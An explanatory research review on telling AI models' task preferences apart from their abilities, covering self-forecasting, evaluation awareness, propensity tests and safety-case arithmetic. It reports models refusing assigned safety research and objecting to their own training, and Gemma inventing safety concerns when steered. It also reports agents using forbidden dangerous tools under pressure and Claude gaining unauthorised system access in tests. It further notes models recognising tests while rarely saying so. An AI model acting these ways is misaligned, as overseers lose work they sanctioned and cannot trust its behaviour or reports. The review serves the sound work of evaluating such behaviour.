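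In the second and third rows, the guide is the sensible choice given model B's forecasts, so model B's judgement is at fault. In the last row, model B picks the guide even though its forecasts favour the bug. This suggests a different aim, or a habit such as picking the last item on the list. With many such choices, the tester can replace measured success with the forecasts in the formula that separates taste from competence.

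The tester can then put the correct figures in the prompt and offer the list again. If model B switches to the bug, the team can solve the problem by giving it better information. If it still picks the guide, the team needs to change the instructions, retrain the model or choose the jobs itself.

The question about value has to name a standard, as in "How much would this help the library's users?", so that the team can check the answer. If the question is only "How valuable is this?", the model may apply its own standard, and the team could mistake a different aim for an error. A model might also give low forecasts for jobs it tends to avoid, which is another reason to ask for the forecasts in a separate session.

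In the Infinity Machine's runs, the scout's recorded reasons are consistent with trying to break records. It chose the sorting network because evolutionary search had improved the entries for 28 to 30 inputs but never the one for 31, and it chose the code because researchers had improved neighbouring entries but not that one. In run 1 it relied on an out-of-date record of 215 words, although a public leaderboard already listed 223, and it chose a problem that many other agents had been competing on for weeks. These look more like errors of judgement than signs that it had a different aim. But stated reasons can be wrong, and Ganesan's report gives no forecasts of success to compare with the results.

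### Forecasting one's own success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) makes nearly the comparison that this test needs. Models were offered a series of nine contracts, each for a short programming task. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it had to attempt the task and then learned the result.

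If the estimated chance is p̂, the expected profit from accepting is

p̂ × $1 − (1 − p̂) × $1 = $(2p̂ − 1),

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p̂ is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that each model could do half of them. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. A model that puts its chances at 80% every time would expect 60 cents, accept everything and earn nothing on average.

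Every model was overconfident. After eight contracts, they had failed half the tasks they accepted, but all of them still predicted success on the ninth more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own forecasts. The models showed poor judgement and no sign of a different aim, in the terms of the table for model B.

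One reason for caution is that the models gave their forecasts alongside their decisions, which may have made the two more consistent. The researchers also allowed each model its own attitude to risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did, which they interpret as strong risk aversion, but its stated forecasts may not have been the ones that guided its decisions. The models were also older, had reasoning turned off, and chose only between one task and no task. Money was the only reward, so the experiment could reveal little about their other preferences.

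Stronger models were still overconfident on harder work in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 software tasks that each required changes to several files. A separate agent running on the same model predicted whether each attempt would succeed, first after reading the task and the existing code, then after seeing the finished work.

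| Model | Actual success | Forecast after seeing the finished work | AUROC of the forecast before starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and with only 100 tasks, even the two better scores could be due to luck. Overconfidence also persists in some newer models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder benchmark, they overestimated by 15 and 41 points.

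Overconfidence does more damage to an agent's choices when harder tasks are worth more. If tasks are equally valuable, an agent that overrates its chances on all of them by the same amount will still rank them correctly, although it will accept some it should decline. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of its own success, made before starting, averaged 99%. Suppose an agent puts its chances at 99% on every task, but actually succeeds at 95% of easy tasks worth 1 point and 20% of hard tasks worth 3. The easy task is the better choice, with an expected value of 0.95 points against 0.60. But the agent expects 2.97 points from the hard task and 0.99 from the easy one, so it picks a task it will usually fail.

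Models sometimes give up too readily on famous open problems. In the Infinity Machine's first session on one of the quantum problems, two of the six agents didn't search at all, and one of these called the task an open research problem. In the next session, with new strategies, another agent broke the record. In run 2 of the later series, two of the six agents judged further search hopeless and returned the solution they had started with. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical about the Riemann hypothesis because it had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. OpenAI insisted on a full solution in its prompt, which may have guarded against the same reaction.

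A model's training data mostly describes weaker models, so it would not be surprising if the model underestimated its chances of solving famous problems. If models are generally overconfident about routine tasks and pessimistic about open problems, an agent left to choose would attempt too many routine tasks that it can't finish and too few open problems that it could solve. So far the evidence on open problems consists of a few cases in which an agent's pessimism turned out to be wrong, and people are less likely to write about the cases in which it was right. A tester could avoid this selection bias by collecting the model's forecasts for a set of open problems and then assigning it all of them.

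### Judging what is worth doing

The value of research is harder to forecast than its success, because there is often no agreed answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a researcher who was strongly confident had scored one at least two points above the other.

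Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, and no other model did significantly better than chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly ahead of guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest.

Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would score 77%, based on a comparison of the preferred proposals with scores from other researchers. Before discussion, and with unsure judgements included, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence raised agreement to 68%, and the larger gap in scores raised it further. The test therefore covers the clearer cases, and models do poorly even on those. However, it measures agreement with a small group of researchers, and nobody has carried out the proposals to find out which were better.

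Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. This looks more like a different aim than a lack of knowledge, because the models judged the proposals better without the question. With so few pairs, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

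In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The models reached 26% of the human level at matching the papers that researchers cited and 18% at matching their ideas. They often found the tasks and methods that a field went on to work on, but rarely the specific approach. These scores measure similarity to human choices, not quality, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026 would count as a miss.

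Another question with an objective answer is which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas with known results from public leaderboards and used them to train small models to predict the winner. These results don't show whether the benchmark was worth improving on, so an agent could become excellent at these forecasts and still choose unimportant problems.

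### Choices during a project

After choosing a problem, an agent makes many smaller choices, which are easier to test because the goal is fixed. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) added a separate model to a research agent to choose which candidate solutions were worth running. The best versions matched the unguided agent's 24-hour results in about 15 hours. Some versions could run small pilot experiments before deciding, so the gain may come partly from extra evidence and not only from better judgement. Either way, an agent can waste over a third of its time on poor choices even when someone else has set the problem.

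*R³-Bench* (2026) tests a similar skill in a contest where the agent gets several problems and one shared budget. It may skip any problem to use more of the budget on the others. Models struggle with this, according to the paper's title. A low score could come from wrong forecasts of how much of the budget each problem will use or from a reluctance to leave problems unanswered. The same comparison of forecasts and choices would help distinguish the two.

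In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found that different models can fail at the same kind of choice in opposite ways. Their simulated laboratory gives noisy measurements, and the agent must divide a fixed budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Of five models, three spent most of their budget on retests, while another trusted single readings. On one set of simulated data, every model ended with a worse final pick than a basic scripted strategy. For the model that trusted single readings, retesting its top candidates at the end recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one. Telling every agent to check its results more would therefore help that model a little and make the three that already retested heavily worse.

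Agents can also change the problem when the work gets difficult. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When early experiments gave weak results, AI reviewers identified many of the same faults as the human experts. But the agents mostly dealt with minor comments, added qualifications or switched to less ambitious hypotheses. They had received the criticism, so a lack of information doesn't explain these choices. They may have been unable to fix the main faults, or they may have preferred a claim they could defend to one that was worth testing. Assigning the original hypothesis again, and telling the agent not to weaken it, would help to show which.

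## Whether measured choices carry over to other settings

A research agent's list of candidate questions can change almost completely when someone rewrites the sentences that set its field. A measured q may therefore predict behaviour poorly under other instructions. The library team knows that model B picked the guide in 75 of 100 short sessions. It also wants to know whether B will neglect the bug during a week of unsupervised work, advise users that documentation matters more than lost data, or write careless code when someone assigns it the bug. The same preference could support one of these predictions without supporting the others.

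### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested several such predictions at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. Five models from two developers compared 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and picked the one in each pair that they judged to have the more positive impact on the world. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer, and the two methods gave almost the same order, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92. The researchers call the models A to E and don't identify them or the recipients.

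In separate sessions, simulated users asked which of two recipients should get $1,000 of lottery winnings, or how to divide $100,000. Other users wanted help with a yes-or-no reading question and promised to donate their prize money to a named recipient if the answer was right. Agents also worked on general assistant tasks and easy hacking exercises. Success in either would supposedly earn money for one of the model's five favourite or five least favourite recipients.

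The table shows the correlation between a model's preference for a recipient and how favourably the model treated that recipient. A positive number means that preferred recipients did better.

| Behaviour | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Advice on dividing $100,000 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
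| Fewer refusals to give advice | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy on reading questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| Fewer refusals on reading questions | No refusals | No refusals | 0.69 | −0.54 | 0.23 |
| Success on agent tasks | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The preferences predicted advice almost perfectly, but "Which has the most positive impact?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. A model that gave unrelated answers to them would be hard to use.

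The refusals matter more in practice, because a user who asks about one cause can't see that the model would have answered more readily about another. The reasons that models C, D and E gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. They called the matter a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals to advise on the quarter of recipients they most preferred, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals for the quarter they least preferred.

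Model D refused donation advice more often for recipients it ranked low, but it refused reading questions more often for recipients it ranked high. A tester who extrapolated from the donation advice would have predicted the wrong direction for the reading questions.

The effects on accuracy were tiny even where they were clear. Model C answered 88.9% of the reading questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlations for Models A and E could easily be due to chance. Model D's correlation narrowly missed the threshold that Slama and colleagues had set in advance, but met it on a second set of questions.

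The agent tasks could not have revealed an effect as small as model C's. If agents succeed about 80% of the time, comparing two sets of 400 attempts, as in the hacking exercises, reliably detects only differences of about eight percentage points or more. A large effect on agents' work is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The researchers also set reasoning as low as they could, so these results describe fairly automatic behaviour.

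### Do preferred rewards improve the work?

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a June 2026 paper by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, tests the link between preference and effort more thoroughly. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won.

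Zhou and Ackerman ranked outcomes by each model's own choices, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices on held-out pairs. But when judges compared entries written for an outcome in a model's top third with entries written for one in its bottom third, the entries for the top-third outcome won only 51.2% of the time.

That figure would be hard to interpret without further tests. The judges might not recognise better work, the models might already be doing their best, or the models might ignore anything a prompt promises. The second possibility is plausible because, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same experiments, even the strongest encouragement the researchers could devise did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. The researchers chose the writing tasks because encouragement did make a difference there.

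They then ran the same kind of comparison with other changes to the prompt:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Comparisons won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
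| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The effort instruction shows that the models could do better and that the judges could tell the difference. The harmful outcomes, such as funding for weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, show that the quality of the models' work depended on what their success would fund. The models sometimes refused these prompts, but the researchers removed refusals before judging, so the 40.5% reflects poorer work when the models did attempt the task.

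The preferred rewards may still have been too weak. In that case, larger differences in ranking should have produced larger differences in quality, but Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either. The confidence interval does not rule out a true win rate of about 53%, which would be a very small effect.

The controls are limited because none is quite like a reward. A model told to try harder only has to follow the instruction, whereas a model given a promise about pandas has to infer that trying harder would help. Training against harmful requests could also make a model do worse work for a harmful cause, even if it has no general tendency to work for what it prefers. The post mentions one exception to the null result. When policies were ranked furthest apart, the preferred one won more often, apparently because the models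 did worse work for policies they ranked very low. This could mean that aversion affects effort more readily than attraction does, but the evidence is a single data point.

The experimenters assigned every task and changed only what success would bring, so this null result concerns the quality of assigned work and doesn't show which tasks a model would choose. A model could write equally good essays whether success would benefit pandas or cockroaches, and still pick essays over translations every time. The finding that models avoid long, tedious lists therefore stands. The result does count against treating a model's ranking of outcomes as a list of goals it will work towards.

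A tester has to let the model choose between tasks to find out whether the beneficiary affects its choice. Kumar and colleagues did this with their pool of tasks for different beneficiaries. The original Qwen3-32B preferred helping the user to helping a third party by 1.57 on their preference scale. In copies trained on documents that describe AI users as exploitative, the figure fell to 0.15. The beneficiary therefore affected which task the model picked, but how much depended on how its training documents described people. The pattern was less clear in a second model, OLMo.

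### A signal that carries over

Gilg and colleagues have some of the best evidence that a preference measured from task choices can affect other behaviour. They found a pattern in Gemma-3-27B's internal activity that predicts and controls its choices between tasks, and that also affected the model when it wasn't offered a choice. Adding the pattern raised the share of harmful requests Gemma fulfilled from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse some harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals.

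This result shows that choosing a task and agreeing to do one depend partly on the same internal mechanisms. It doesn't show that Gemma is ordinarily more likely to break its rules for a task it prefers, because changing the model's internals is far stronger than anything that happens in ordinary use.

The result doesn't extend to every model. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, a pattern found in the same way predicted preferences even better, with a correlation of 0.94 for new tasks and 0.87 for new topics. But adding it to the model's activity did not control Qwen's choices as it had Gemma's. So a pattern that predicts choices well can't necessarily be used to change them. The researchers suggest that Qwen's different architecture may explain why the pattern didn't control its choices.

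### How choices shift with the persona

A *persona* is the character a model plays, whether that character comes from a prompt or from training. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's task preferences with six persona prompts and with none. With the mathematician prompt, Gemma's favourite tasks included a physics problem about colliding steel balls, and one of its least favourite was a story about a dog and a cat who become friends. With the slacker prompt, it liked a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals.

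The correlation between a persona's preferences and the ordinary assistant's ranged from −0.15 for an evil character to about 0.45. Even the closest persona's preferences therefore shared only about a fifth of their variance with the assistant's.

The prompts nearly spell out these shifts, which makes them less surprising. For example, the slacker is told that it would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one. The researchers also chose personas that differ from one another, including one that despises creative writing, which most companies would have no reason to put in a persona.

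Plainer prompts are a better guide to ordinary use. On a sample of 200 tasks, telling Gemma "You are a helpful assistant" left its preferences almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.975. Telling it that it adored or hated cheese shifted its choices of tasks about cheese, and the internal pattern predicted those shifts closely (r = 0.95). A persona can therefore change a model's preferences about one topic or nearly all its preferences, depending on what the prompt contains.

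The pattern the researchers found in the ordinary assistant still partly worked under the other personas. By adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other, they could move a persona's chance of picking a given task from about 5% to 95% on average. The pattern also weakly predicted the evil character's preferences (a correlation of 0.24), although those preferences tended slightly to be the opposite of the assistant's.

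The pattern is less likely to carry over to personas built in by training. When Gilg and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen to be sadistic, the pattern from the ordinary model had almost no relation to the new preferences (r = −0.10). In a small Llama model, a similar pattern partly carried over to eleven characters that other researchers had built in by lighter training. A developer who retrains a model should therefore measure its choices again rather than rely on a detector built for the earlier version.

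### Do models have stable preferences at all?

Some researchers doubt that a model's measured choices carry over to other settings. In 2025 Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck put models in a game where earning the most points brought a penalty such as shutdown. According to a summary by Slama and colleagues, most of the models lacked a unified set of preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell warned in the same year that the format of a question strongly affects which preferences a test finds. Wang and colleagues point out that the medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues found only moderate coherence.

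The evidence suggests that the choices are stable as long as the circumstances stay the same, and that some changes of circumstance matter much more than others. It is hard to argue that the choices are mostly noise when a ranking predicts 94% of unseen choices and an internal pattern can reverse a choice.

Gemma's scores changed little when the pool of tasks changed. Gilg and colleagues removed one of their five collections of tasks at a time and recalculated the scores, and the remaining tasks' new scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the original ones. By contrast, Claude Mythos Preview's ranking changed a good deal when Anthropic asked it for the most helpful task. The models and tests differ, but the results suggest that a tester should worry more about the instruction than about which other tasks were in the pool.

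The disagreement is partly about what "stable" should mean. A person who is cautious with money and reckless on a bicycle may have settled habits in both. Calling that person's attitude to risk unstable would be correct in the sense that it differs between settings, but would hide how easy the behaviour is to predict in each. This is why the definition of q includes the context c.

### When the model suspects a test

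*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can distort any evaluation, but tests of choice are especially vulnerable. A model that notices a capability test can fail on purpose, but it can't display an ability it lacks. In a test of choice, it can change its choice in either direction, because picking one task over another takes no skill.

Suppose a model picks the bug 70% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test sessions but only 5% of real ones, it will pick the bug in 58% of test sessions (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10%) and 13% of real ones (0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10%). Running more tests would make the 58% estimate more precise, but it would still overstate how often the model picks the bug in real sessions.

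Models have become better at telling tests from real use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) showed that a simple program could separate test prompts from real ones by reading the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models.

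According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If both figures describe the same sessions, a tester who discarded every run in which the model said it was being tested would still keep nearly all the runs in which it recognised the test. Anthropic has since released newer models.

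There is evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and less common when they added it. Testers could vary awareness in the same way while a model chooses from a menu of ordinary tasks, to see whether its choices change.

Wang and colleagues think the problem is smaller for their own experiments, because most of the choices had no obvious right answer and the models had to do the tasks they chose. This argument works well for a choice between 40 Roman numerals and 80, where a model can't easily guess what an evaluator hopes to see. It is much weaker when one option is harmful, when the model's own welfare is at stake, or when one of the tasks involves a bug that destroys users' files. Even without knowing the right answer, a model might also choose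 differently depending on who it thinks the work is for. It might pick the more interesting task for a researcher and the more useful one for a waiting customer.

A reader raised the same objection in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, suggesting that the models could probably tell the writing competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had changed the models' work in exactly the same prompts, and that the models seldom expressed suspicion in their reasoning. The first point is some evidence against the objection, although a model might avoid helping to fund a weapon even in a story it didn't believe. The second is weaker evidence, since Opus 4.6 rarely mentioned its awareness either.

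### Finding out what changes a choice

If a model's behaviour depends on circumstances, a tester can measure that dependence directly. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied actions that people would disapprove of, such as an email assistant not sending a message its user asked for, or a spam filter hiding a security alert about an AI system. They were more interested in how much the rate of such actions changes with circumstances than in how high the rate is.

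How often a model behaves a certain way in a test does not show why it does so. If a model interferes with its own shutdown in some scenario, it may have a tendency to protect itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that it would provoke almost any strange behaviour. Running the same scenario without the threat to the model helps to distinguish these explanations.

The researchers varied 12 circumstances in 11 scenarios. They included whether the model's goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether somebody would review its actions, and how much irrelevant material surrounded the task. A computer set each circumstance at random, independently of the others, in more than 600,000 runs with 23 models. The researchers then fitted the formula

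odds of the action = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

where the odds are the probability that the model takes the action divided by the probability that it doesn't, b sets the starting level, and each c is the effect of one circumstance. Because exp turns sums into products, each circumstance multiplies the odds. A change from 1% to 2% and a change from 33% to 50% both roughly double them.

The library team could use the same method on its list. Model B picks the bug 10% of the time, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose asking for the most helpful job multiplies the odds by 6, and mentioning users who have lost files multiplies them by 3. The first change alone would raise the share to 40%, and the second alone would raise it to 25%. Both together would give odds of 18 to 9, or 67%. This prediction assumes that neither change alters the other's effect, which the team can check by trying both at once.

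Järviniemi and colleagues found that giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with people's wishes, had the expected effect in 92% of the cases where the effect was clear. Whether the action would achieve anything mattered much less. They take this as some evidence that the models were responding to striking features of the story more than they were calculating consequences, although the story's hints about consequences were also subtler.

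More irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, and it had almost no effect on Google's. Real working sessions usually contain a lot of such material, so tests with short, tidy prompts could underestimate misbehavior in some models and overestimate it in others.

The method also guards against mistaking chance for the effect of a changed circumstance, which is easy to do with menus. The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions of the scenarios, so the researchers revised the scenarios until they did. If they had revised a scenario containing a threat until one model misbehaved, and then removed the threat, misbehaviour would probably have dropped even if the threat had no effect, because they had kept a version in which it happened to be high. They therefore tested each revision on random combinations of circumstances and randomly chosen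 models. A tester who tries 20 menus and keeps the one with the most striking choice runs the same risk, and should at least repeat the measurement before changing anything.

Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their artificial scenario to provoke bad behaviour, that some models' outputs showed suspicion that it was a test, and that the results may not hold in real use. A team that wants to forecast a model's choices in its own work therefore still has to test the model under conditions close to that work.

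Anyone who reports a measured choice should therefore state the menu, the prompt and the persona. For model B, they would report that it picked the guide from a list of three jobs in 75 of 100 fresh sessions, when told to pick something useful and given no persona. If the team later adds a fourth job, asks for the most helpful one, or tells B that it is the engineer responsible for users' data, the team needs to measure the choice again.

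## Using both measures in reports and safety decisions

A single evaluation can estimate both p and q if the tester runs the same model on the same pool of tasks in two ways. In one arm, a computer assigns tasks at random. In the other, the model picks a task from a menu. The tools, budget and scoring stay the same, and every run starts in a fresh session.

The assigned arm gives success rates that the model's choices can't affect. The choice arm shows how often the model picks each kind of task and its success rates on the tasks it picks. Those success rates can differ from the assigned arm's because the model may pick the easier tasks within each kind.

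Suppose the library team collects several hundred real jobs, split equally among bugs, slow functions and guides, and runs model B 300 times in each arm. The figures are invented.

| Kind of job | Success when assigned | Share of picks | Success when picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Slow function | 70% | 15% | 80% |
| Guide | 95% | 75% | 97% |

Model B finishes 82% of its jobs in the assigned arm and 94% in the choice arm. If rᵢ is the share of assigned attempts at each kind (here a third), p′ᵢ is the success rate on picked jobs, C is the completion rate in the choice arm and A is the average in the assigned arm, the gap splits into two parts:

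C − A = Σ (qᵢ − rᵢ)pᵢ + Σ qᵢ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ)

The first sum is 8 percentage points, which model B gains by picking kinds of work at which it rarely fails. The second is 4 points, which it gains by doing better on the jobs it picks within each kind. The second figure is less certain because model B would pick only about 30 bugs in 300 runs. Its 90% success rate on those bugs has a standard error of more than 5 points, so its lead over the success rate on assigned bugs could well be chance. A team that cares about a job the model rarely picks needs many more runs in the choice arm.

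### What to publish

A reader who sees only "94% completed" can explain it in several ways. Each item in the table helps to rule one out.

| What to publish | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The menu, its order and any way to decline | The model took a minor job because the list held nothing better |
| Every attempt, including refused and abandoned ones | The success rate is high because the testers left out failures |
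| Success by kind of task, in each arm | The model finishes more work only because it picks easier work |
| The choice distribution and the number of runs | Two models with the same completion rate also choose the same work |
| The full prompts, persona and temperature | The preference came from a hint in the instructions |
| The budget for each attempt, and what the model spent | The model failed at long tasks, or avoided them, because it was short of money or time |

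If a tester publishes the full prompts, later models may learn the test from their training data. The tester can reduce this problem by keeping some of the prompts private and publishing only the results for those.

Refusals are easy to leave out of a report and can be the most important result. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to work on safety research, objecting to its direction or scope, or to taking part in their own training.

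A company that looked only at the sabotage rate would have been reassured, even if much of its safety research was not getting done. If it had looked only at success rates, it might have concluded that the models lacked the skill. Souly and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they recorded refusals as results. Anthropic has since released models that may refuse more or less often.

### "It cannot" and "it would not"

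Developers and governments use both measures in *safety cases*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024, AISI published a template for "inability" arguments, which aim to show that a system lacks the skills for a cyberattack. Whether a model would choose to do something harmful matters only if it is able to do it. In that case, the developer has to argue that the model would not do it, or that safeguards would stop it.

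A simple product shows where each argument applies:

expected harmful events = N × q × p

The expected number of successful harmful actions is N × q × p, where N is the number of opportunities, q is the probability that the model chooses the harmful action at each one, and p is the probability that it then succeeds. With a million opportunities, a q of 1 in 10,000 and a p of 20%, the expected number is 20. An inability argument gives an upper bound on p, and a propensity argument gives one on q. Safeguards can lower N by removing opportunities, or p by blocking attempts.

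Testing alone can't set a very low upper limit on q, the rate at which a model makes harmful choices. A model with rate q would make no harmful choice in 300 trials with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 1%. So 300 clean trials still allow a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 10,000 harmful choices in a million delegations. More generally, n clean trials allow a rate of up to about 3/n. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, and they would need to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaved the same way in both.

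Evidence about ability can tighten the limit, because the two factors multiply. If the model also failed all 300 times when testers assigned it the harmful task, p is at most about 1% as well. The product of the two limits is 0.01%, which lowers the limit from 10,000 events per million delegations to 100.

But this calculation can give a number that is far too low if the model chooses harm mainly where it is likely to succeed. Suppose that in 99% of situations the model never attempts harm and could not succeed if it did, while in the other 1% it always tries and always succeeds. Its average q and average p are both 1%, so multiplying them gives 100 harmful events per million situations. The true number is 10,000. The p in the formula therefore has to be the success rate in the situations where the model chooses to attempt harm, and a test that assigns harmful tasks at random may not measure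 that.

A rate of harmful choices also means little unless the developer reports how many sessions gave the model an opportunity to do harm, and it is hard to say what counts as an opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, a rate of about 1 in 120 million. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts had shown enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and dividing by that number gives a rate of about 1 in 2.3 million.

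### A safe tool and a dangerous one

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure q for harmful actions separately from ability. It gives models tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself or gathering resources. Each task comes with a safe tool and a dangerous one. The instructions say that both tools achieve the same result, but they forbid the dangerous one and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, so a model needs no real skill in biology to choose the dangerous one.

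Each of the 979 scenarios has six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or the threat of replacement. If the model has not used the dangerous tool, it receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. The score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the dangerous tool at least once. The table shows six of the 12 models. The last column gives scores when the dangerous tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same warning.

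| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The two Gemini models behaved very differently without pressure but almost the same under it, so a test without pressure would have been a poor guide to their behavior under pressure. The tool's name also had a striking effect. The results page for Scale AI's *PropensityBench* gives the example of renaming a tool from "use_fake_data" to "use_synthetic_data". When asked, the models identified the dangerous tool as forbidden in more than 99% of cases, so they hadn't misunderstood the rule.

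In the actual runs, however, the safe tool always returns an error, so only the dangerous one can finish the task, even though the two are nominally equally good. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model will break a rule when the permitted method keeps failing. This is useful to know about an agent, but the same model might almost never use the dangerous tool if the safe one worked. The 18.6% also doesn't measure a free choice between two working tools, because the safe tool fails even before the first message arrives.

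Scores may also rise under pressure because the model gets more chances to use the dangerous tool. A model that receives all 12 messages has 13 rounds in which to use it, and a single use counts. If GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the tool in each round, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in 46% of scenarios (1 − 0.953¹³), which is almost exactly its score under pressure. The same calculation gives only 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half of its actual score, so repetition alone can't explain that result. Replacing the urgent messages with 12 neutral reminders would show how much of the rise comes from pressure.

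Sehwag and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they conclude that ability and propensity are largely separate. But with only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.65, so a fairly strong positive or negative correlation is still possible. The table is better evidence for their conclusion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both among the strongest models of their time, yet one used the dangerous tool more than seven times as often as the other.

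### An attack on a real project

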